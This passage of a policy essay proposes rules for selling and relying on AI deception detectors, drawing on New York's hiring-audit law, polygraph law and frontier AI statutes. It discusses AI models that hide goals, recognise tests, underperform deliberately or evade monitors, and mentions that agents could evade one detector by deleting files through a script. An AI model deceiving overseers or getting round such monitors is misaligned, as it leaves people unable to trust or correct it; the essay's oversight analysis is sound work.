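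Buyers can use the last two rows to judge when to stop relying on the figures. A company that learns about the problem with scripts can stop its agents from running them or check those sessions by hand. Disclosing the conditions that void the results prevents a seller from quoting a rate for a model nobody uses any more.

### What happened when New York City required published audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest thing to a trial of such a rule. Since July 2023, employers that rely heavily on software to decide whom to hire or promote in the city have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary on their website and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 40/50, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally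 treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city set no minimum.

In late 2023 Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes each. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%), with 11 employers posting both.

Fewer than 95% of the employers may have broken the law, because some may not have used such software and others may have sent their notices by email. Each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

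In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found 44 reports containing 116 audits in a search that ran until November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. Many of the audits revealed little. A few relied on applicant scores from a random number generator. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed", but the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

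Missing data was a bigger problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where an audit reported how many applicants had missing data, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the ratios could change. If all of these applicants had belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants, 28% could have been.

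The city did little to enforce the law. The New York State Comptroller audited the first two years of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Neither review examined the much larger number of employers that had published nothing.

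The department mostly waited for complaints, and very few arrived. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for a consulting firm that conducts these audits, reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, but declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

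Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more staff, a larger budget and an interest in algorithmic decision-making.

### Why the New York law produced so few audits

The law's design had a flaw that better enforcement would not have fixed. An employer could avoid having to publish an audit by giving some other factor as much weight as the software's score, and nobody outside the company could check the weighting. One employer might therefore have to publish an audit when another using identical software did not.

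The city also placed the duty on employers, although most rent the software from a seller. The employer and its auditor often could not examine the system or its training data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules left auditors to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Publishing could be riskier for an employer than staying silent, because a rejected applicant could use a low ratio as evidence in a discrimination case. That might cost the employer far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. Some auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers withheld bad results. The later sample supports that suspicion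 less, because 53% of its audits included at least one ratio below 0.8.

The city kept no central register, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits. Some employers or auditors had replaced the previous year's audit at the same web address, and without version numbers the researchers could not tell whether the software had also changed. The required measure also poorly reflected how employers used the software. For software that scores applicants, auditors had to report how many people in each group scored above the median, but employers set their own cut-offs.

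A rule for deception detectors could avoid most of these faults. Any seller that advertises a product as detecting deception or verifying alignment should have to file a disclosure sheet in a public register before making the claim. A seller could reword its advertisement to avoid the rule, but only by giving up the claim. The register should keep every old version of each sheet. Anyone could then check an advertisement against the register, and a missing sheet would be a clear violation.

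Sellers should also face less risk from honestly reporting a poor result than from filing nothing. The regulator could set a substantial fine for failing to file and promise not to treat a low detection rate as a violation in itself, as long as the advertising matches it. False entries would still count as deceptive.

Connecticut requires less. From October 2027, employers there must tell people when they use such software, what it is for and what data it analyses, but they will not need an audit, according to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). This is cheaper for employers, but applicants will not learn how well the software works.

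### Who should see what

Under the AI Act, buyers of a high-risk system receive the instructions for use, while the authorities can inspect the technical documentation and test data but must protect trade secrets. The same division of information would suit deception detectors.

| Reader | What they should see |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The sheet and all its earlier versions |
| Buyers, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary | The tester's full report, results for each model and kind of lie, the threshold calculation, details of known failures and some sample transcripts |
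| The regulator | All transcripts, labels and scores, the records of abandoned tests, and access to run its own cases through the product |

Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the public sheet, since a rival could not rebuild Plumbline's judge from knowing that it catches 82% of certain lies. It is a stronger reason to withhold the judge's prompts or a customer's transcripts. But a regulator can often test a product without taking a copy of it. Gerchick and colleagues suggest giving auditors a remote connection to run any tests they like without seeing the model's weights.

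Test cases need more protection, from AI developers as well as sellers. Developers might collect published cases from the internet as training data, and their models could then learn to recognise the test. Only retired cases should therefore be public.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Outsiders found the threshold error behind one probe's 96% detection rate only because the code was public. Sellers could publish the code that calculates their error rates even if they keep the test cases private. They could also publish a cryptographic hash of the test set, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered a single case. The regulator could later use it to check that the cases in its files were the ones the seller had used.

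Publishing known failures could help someone evade the detector. A malicious user who reads Plumbline's sheet will learn to avoid detection by deleting files through a script, and an AI agent with internet access might too. The public sheet should describe the weakness in general terms and leave the details needed to exploit it to the buyer's report. Hiding the weakness from buyers would be worse, because they could not guard against it.

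### Whether disclosure is enough

There is a good case for requiring only disclosure. A bank that already employs people to check its statistical models can read the seller's disclosure sheet, plant deceptive transcripts among its own and see how many the product flags. It can judge better than a regulator whether the product is worth the price. Requiring only disclosure also avoids the problem of setting a pass mark. This argument is persuasive when the buyers are experts, as long as somebody checks that the sheets are true.

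A disclosure sheet does not help the people affected by the AI system, because they never see it. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to answer patients' questions about their bills. A patient will not know which detector monitors the agent, if any does, and cannot choose another. The hospital's interests may also differ from the patient's. A lie that the detector misses could cost the patient money and the hospital nothing, while every false alarm takes up staff time. Even a well-informed hospital might therefore set a higher threshold for flagging lies than its patients would want.

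Giving patients the sheet would probably achieve little. Applicants in New York were entitled to a notice, but trained students who looked for one often failed to find it after clicking through an average of 17 pages. A public register would help patients indirectly, because a journalist or a patients' group could look up the product and complain about it. But the hospital would still choose the threshold, so a regulator would need rules for the hospital as well as the seller to protect patients.

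## Which uses to restrict

Regulators would need new rules for the hospital, because the existing laws on lie detection protect only people. In 1988 the U.S. Congress defined a lie detector as a device used to judge the honesty "of an individual", and the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work applies only to natural persons. Neither law limits how a hospital tests the honesty of its AI billing agent or how heavily it relies on the result.

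Legislatures should not close the gap by extending the 1988 Act to AI systems. The Act forbids most private employers from even asking for a lie detector test. Under the same ban, a company would break the law by checking its own agent for deception, which regulators should want it to do often.

### Which reasons carry over

Congress wrote most of the Act to protect the person being tested. A job applicant may be frightened, may feel unable to refuse, and may lose a job because of one wrong result. A tester can ask an AI model the same question a thousand times without doing the kind of harm Congress had in mind. False alarms about a model still hurt somebody, such as a small developer that loses a contract, but businesses can settle much of that between themselves.

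Relying on a wrong result from an AI deception detector causes almost the same harm as relying on a wrong polygraph result. The National Research Council warned in 2003 that officials who believed in the polygraph might relax other precautions. A hospital that trusts a clean result may likewise stop checking its billing agent, and its patients may pay bills they do not owe. When the 1988 Act allows a polygraph test, it limits how an employer may act on a failure. Rules for AI deception detectors need to cover in more detail what a company may do after a pass.

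### Ranking the uses

The harm from a wrong answer depends on whether anything else is likely to catch the mistake and, if nothing does, on who is harmed. The table lists uses roughly from least to most harmful when mistaken, with the scoring of people last because it raises different objections.

| Use | What a wrong answer costs | Proposed rule | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and debugging | Researchers' time | Free use | The 1988 Act left polygraph research and sales alone |
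| One alarm among several | Reviewers' time, or a lie that another check may still catch | Use with conditions | The National Research Council's advice to treat a failed polygraph as a reason to investigate |
| Pricing insurance | Mostly the insurer's own money | Use with conditions | Discounts for cars with airbags |
| Proof of legal compliance | A dangerous system that officials have stopped watching | Supporting evidence only | Courts' power to exclude polygraph results |
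| Shield from liability | Losses that victims cannot recover | No use for now | FTC policy that industry approval does not automatically protect an advertiser |
| Sole basis for deployment | Serious harm that nothing else was in place to catch | No use for now | The 1988 Act's requirement of "additional supporting evidence" |
| Scoring human users | A person's job, benefits or reputation | No use for now | The 1988 Act and the Massachusetts ban |

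Researchers should be free to use any detector, even a bad one, because they can learn a good deal from its failures. But a developer that trains a model against a detector should not later offer that detector's clean result as evidence about the model, because the training may have taught the model to lie in ways the detector misses.

The technical evidence best supports a monitor whose alarms go to a person. Cooney and colleagues think moderate accuracy is enough here, because other methods can make up for what the detector misses. Regulators can set light conditions for this use. Hopkins and colleagues point out that detection helps only if operators can correct the problems it finds, so a company should decide in advance who receives the alarms and give that person the power to stop the agent. The company should also keep its other checks. It could let the monitor block actions automatically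 where someone can quickly undo the block.

An insurer that offers a discount for a clean result is mostly risking its own money. A regulator can allow the discount if the insurer keeps records showing whether customers with clean results make fewer claims.

If a statute shielded companies from lawsuits whenever a detector had found no deception, a customer who lost money because an agent lied would have no claim, even though the detector had missed the lie. Without that shield, a court could still count a company's use of a monitor, and its prompt response to alarms, as signs that it took care.

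Officials may also be tempted to rely too much on detectors, since a clean result gives an understaffed agency a reason to close a case. They should accept a clean result only alongside the detector's error rates, and only as support for other evidence of compliance.

### Scoring the people in the transcripts

A transcript contains the user's words as well as the AI system's, so a judge that rates an agent's honesty can also rate the user's after a small change to its prompt. If an employee tells an agent that a manager has approved a purchase, and the judge scores this as probably false, the employer now has something very like a lie detector result on the employee. The reasons for protecting people who take lie detector tests therefore apply here too.

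Existing law may not stop the employer. The 1988 Act's definition of a lie detector might include this software, but the regulations in eCFR's *Application of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1991) exclude written honesty tests, even machine-scored ones. The employer could argue that scoring typed messages is closer to a written test than to a polygraph, and the employee could reply that nobody had given them a test. The Act does not protect customers or benefit claimants, because it covers only employees and job applicants. In Europe, data protection law would apply, but the ban on inferring emotions does not cover typed words.

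Regulators should ban honesty scores for individual users for now, whether or not the scores are accurate. A monitor for an AI agent would still have to read users' messages to make sense of the agent's replies. Under the ban, an employer could check an employee's claim about a purchase by asking the manager, but could not infer dishonesty from the employee's wording.

The ban should also cover bluffing. American employers are not allowed to suggest during an interview that they might use a polygraph. By the same reasoning, they should not be allowed to hint that an agent's monitor also detects employees' lies.

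### A clean result may not be the only evidence

The most important limit concerns deployment. A regulator could write it as follows.

1. *Before deploying an AI system whose failure could cause serious harm, a company must hold evidence that the system is safe enough for that use. A clean result from an AI deception detector may be part of that evidence but not all of it.*

2. *The other evidence must concern the same danger, and the company must have obtained it without using the detector. The system's own statements about its honesty do not count.*

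3. *A clean result counts only for the version of the system and the kind of work tested. It does not count if the developer trained the system against the detector.*

4. *Before deployment, the company must record why it would still deploy the system if it ignored the clean result, and what would make it withdraw the system.*

5. *A company must meet the same conditions before it uses a clean result to justify reducing human review or other safeguards.*

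The first clause applies whether or not a company uses a detector, so a company cannot avoid the duty by not looking for deception. The regulator would have to list the uses it considers serious, such as moving money, treating patients or releasing one of the most capable models. The list would leave out less serious uses, such as a chatbot that suggests recipes.

American regulations limit the use of polygraph results in much the same way as the third clause. If a security company tests a supermarket guard who has applied for a post at a nuclear power plant, the result can count against the guard's transfer but cannot affect the supermarket job, according to the eCFR.

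The fourth clause borrows from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The code requires a developer to explain why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

None of the clauses limits what a company may do after an alarm. It can pause an agent after a single flag, because an unnecessary pause usually does little harm and is easy to reverse.

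### Two cases

A bank wants an AI agent to pay 50,000 supplier invoices a year. The bank runs 2,000 trial payments and checks the transcripts with Plumbline's transcript judge. The judge flags nine, and reviewers find no deception in any of them.

This result is consistent with a good deal of deception. Suppose the true rate of deception is *r* and the judge catches a share *d* of deceptive transcripts. If the trials are independent, the upper 95% bound on *r* is roughly 3/(2,000 × *d*). With Plumbline's detection rate of 82%, the bound is about 0.18%, or about 90 deceptive payments a year. If the agent lies in a way that the judge catches only 5% of the time, the bound rises to 3%, or 1,500 payments a year.

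Under the draft rule, the bank needs more than the clean result. It could require an employee to approve any payment to a new account or above €5,000, and compare each day's payments with its own ledger. These controls would limit the loss even if the agent lied and the judge missed it. The bank could then truthfully record that it would deploy the agent without the clean result. Complying with the rule would take some staff time.

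The second case is harder. A developer is about to release a very capable model and wants evidence that it has no hidden goal. An activation probe and a transcript judge both find no sign of one. The developer has no ledger to check these results against, because a hidden goal may leave no trace until the model acts on it. The developer could add staged tests in which the model had a chance to misbehave and did not. But a model that recognised the tests might have behaved well for that reason, and the detectors might be wrong about it too.

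More useful evidence would show that the model cannot do serious damage, or that other controls would stop it. For the most capable models, the developer may have neither kind of evidence. The rule would then prevent the developer from releasing the model based on the detectors alone, but would not specify how much further evidence is enough. A regulator would have to judge that case by case.

### How a company could evade the rule

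The polygraph rule's demand for extra evidence is easy to satisfy. Under the regulations in eCFR, an employer can count its original grounds for the test or the employee's own statements. A developer could similarly cite its ordinary launch paperwork or the model's own statement that it has no hidden goals. The second clause is meant to exclude both.

A company might also buy a second detector and call it independent evidence. Hopkins and colleagues found that trained lie detectors did poorly on unfamiliar lies, and they suspect that other safety classifiers may have the same weakness. A second detector should count only if the company can show that the two tend to make different mistakes.

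If an auditor relies only on a detector's clean result, the auditor's certificate gives the company no further evidence. The regulator should ask what the auditor examined.

A seller could also avoid the rule by renaming its product from "deception detection" to "behavioural assurance", so the rule should cover any tool whose result a company uses as evidence that a system is not deceiving anyone.

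The written record is the hardest part to police because almost any company will say it would have gone ahead anyway, and a regulator can rarely disprove this at the time. After an incident, the regulator can compare the record with internal messages, and it could penalise a false entry separately.

### What the frontier AI laws allow

None of the main laws on the most capable models bans reliance on a deception detector. The California Legislature (2025) described the state's law, SB 53, as "a very light-touch approach" that focuses on transparency. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it.

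The framework must describe how the developer assesses risks, uses third parties and decides whether to deploy a model, but the developer chooses what evidence to rely on. A developer could legally adopt and follow a policy that treats a clean detector result as settling whether a model would evade human control. It would have to publish a summary of each assessment and its results, so outsiders could at least object.

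California also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that relied on a bad detector to call its model safe might claim this exception. That defense is weaker now that public research has shown how badly some detectors do on lies that models were trained to tell.

New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include a large developer's failure to comply with its own framework. A developer that wrote the sole-evidence rule into its framework could therefore be fined for breaking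 it, and officials could encourage developers to add the rule without new legislation.

The RAISE Act also leaves other legal duties and remedies intact, so complying with it does not shield a developer from liability. But the developer may still argue that someone else, such as the company that sold it the detector, was responsible for the harm. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final version omits the outside audits in earlier drafts, whereas Illinois will require such audits from 2028. A new state office can write rules under the Act and add reporting requirements. It could probably make developers disclose when a release depended on a detector, but it is less clear whether it could forbid such a release.

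California and New York both require developers to report a model that deceives them in order to subvert their monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In California, the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident. In New York, it has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer with a poor detector will discover and report fewer incidents, so officials should not treat a lack of reports as evidence that models are honest.

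The EU comes closest to a rule against relying on a detector result as sole evidence. Developers of the most capable models can follow a voluntary code (Samwald and colleagues) to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires them to combine model tests with other information, such as past incidents, and to work out how harm might occur. They must then allow a safety margin for errors in the assessment and for safeguards that fail or are subverted. A clean detector result alone could not meet these requirements. Even full adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

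At the same time, the code may increase demand for detectors. Developers must limit deception by a model during its own evaluation, including deliberate underperformance (Apollo Research, 2026), and a detector is an obvious tool for this. But developers must also describe the limits of their safeguards, and the code gives the example of training that makes later bad behaviour harder to identify.

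Most developers must also bring in independent evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, for a model already shown to be comparably safe and for a developer that cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should have access to the model's activations and written reasoning, so they could run their own detectors.

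The California, New York and EU rules apply to developers of the most capable models. They do not cover a bank or a hospital that merely uses one, so financial and health regulators would have to adopt the sole-evidence rule themselves.

### Whether an imperfect monitor is better than none

Opponents of these limits can fairly say that many companies would have no monitor at all without such a detector. The detector in the earlier example found about 73 of the 100 deceptive transcripts among a million, whereas a company that reads no transcripts would find none. Hopkins and colleagues, whose own detectors mostly failed on new kinds of lie, still think a reliable detector would be useful because it would make misbehaviour harder to hide.

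Restrictions could also delay that reliable detector. Sellers improve their products with money and feedback from customers, and customers will pay less for a clean result if it can only support other evidence. Companies will continue to deploy agents during any delay.

A company that runs a monitor also creates records that someone could use against it in court, which gives companies an incentive not to monitor. A regulator can reduce this incentive. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a regulator could apply the same rule to an alarm that a company promptly investigated.

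The reply to the main argument is that a detector can leave a company worse off if it replaces another check. Suppose human reviewers catch 30% of an agent's lies, whatever the kind, and the company buys a detector that catches 73.2% of familiar kinds of lie and 5% of unfamiliar ones. The results below assume that the reviewers and the detector make mistakes independently.

| | Familiar lies caught | Unfamiliar lies caught |
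|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 30% | 30% |
| Detector alone | 73% | 5% |
| Both | 81% | 34% |

A company that keeps its reviewers and adds the detector catches more lies, both familiar and unfamiliar. If it replaces the reviewers with the detector, it catches fewer lies than before when more than about 63% of the agent's lies are unfamiliar, and it has no good way of knowing that share. It will also see few confirmed lies, which may persuade it that the change was safe.

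Nobody knows yet how many buyers would cut their other checks. Some surely will, because reading transcripts is expensive and saving staff time is a large part of a monitor's appeal. The draft rule adds almost no burden for companies that add a detector to their existing checks. The extra burden falls on companies that would rely on the detector alone, and opponents' argument is weakest for those companies.

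### Review dates and the evidence that would loosen each limit

Limits imposed because the science is weak should end when the science improves. From January 2027, California's technology department must review the main definitions in SB 53 every year, and from January 2028, New York's office must publish an annual report with any changes it recommends. Regulators could similarly review these limits every year, starting in January 2028. Each limit except the ban on scoring people should lapse in January 2030 unless the regulator gives reasons for renewing it.

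| Limit | Evidence that would loosen it | When to review |
|---|---|---|
| People must review alarms | The buyer's own records show few false alarms, and staff can undo automatic blocks | After six months of use |
| Insurers must keep records to justify discounts | Claims consistently match the discounts | January 2029 |
| A clean result may not be the only evidence for deployment | The detector catches at least 95% of unfamiliar lies, with false alarms below 0.1%, on several families of models trained to evade it | January 2028, then yearly |
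| A clean result only supports proof of compliance | A public test exists, with secret cases and ground truth that researchers broadly accept | January 2028, then yearly |
| No liability shield | Several years of claims show much smaller losses from systems with clean results | January 2030 |
| No honesty scores for users | Accuracy alone would not be enough | When a legislature chooses |

The figures for deployment are debatable, but the regulator should set them before the tests so that neither sellers nor critics can change them afterwards. Cooney and colleagues suggest a test in which one team builds models that lie and another tries to catch them without too many false alarms. They did not train models to evade the detectors in their own study, but they consider doing so an important next step. If a detector passes, the regulator should accept it as the only evidence, starting with systems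 whose mistakes a company can reverse, such as an agent that drafts payments but cannot send them.

Regulators should also be able to use the reviews to tighten a limit. If inspectors find that companies with monitors are laying off their human reviewers, a regulator could set a minimum amount of human review for serious uses.
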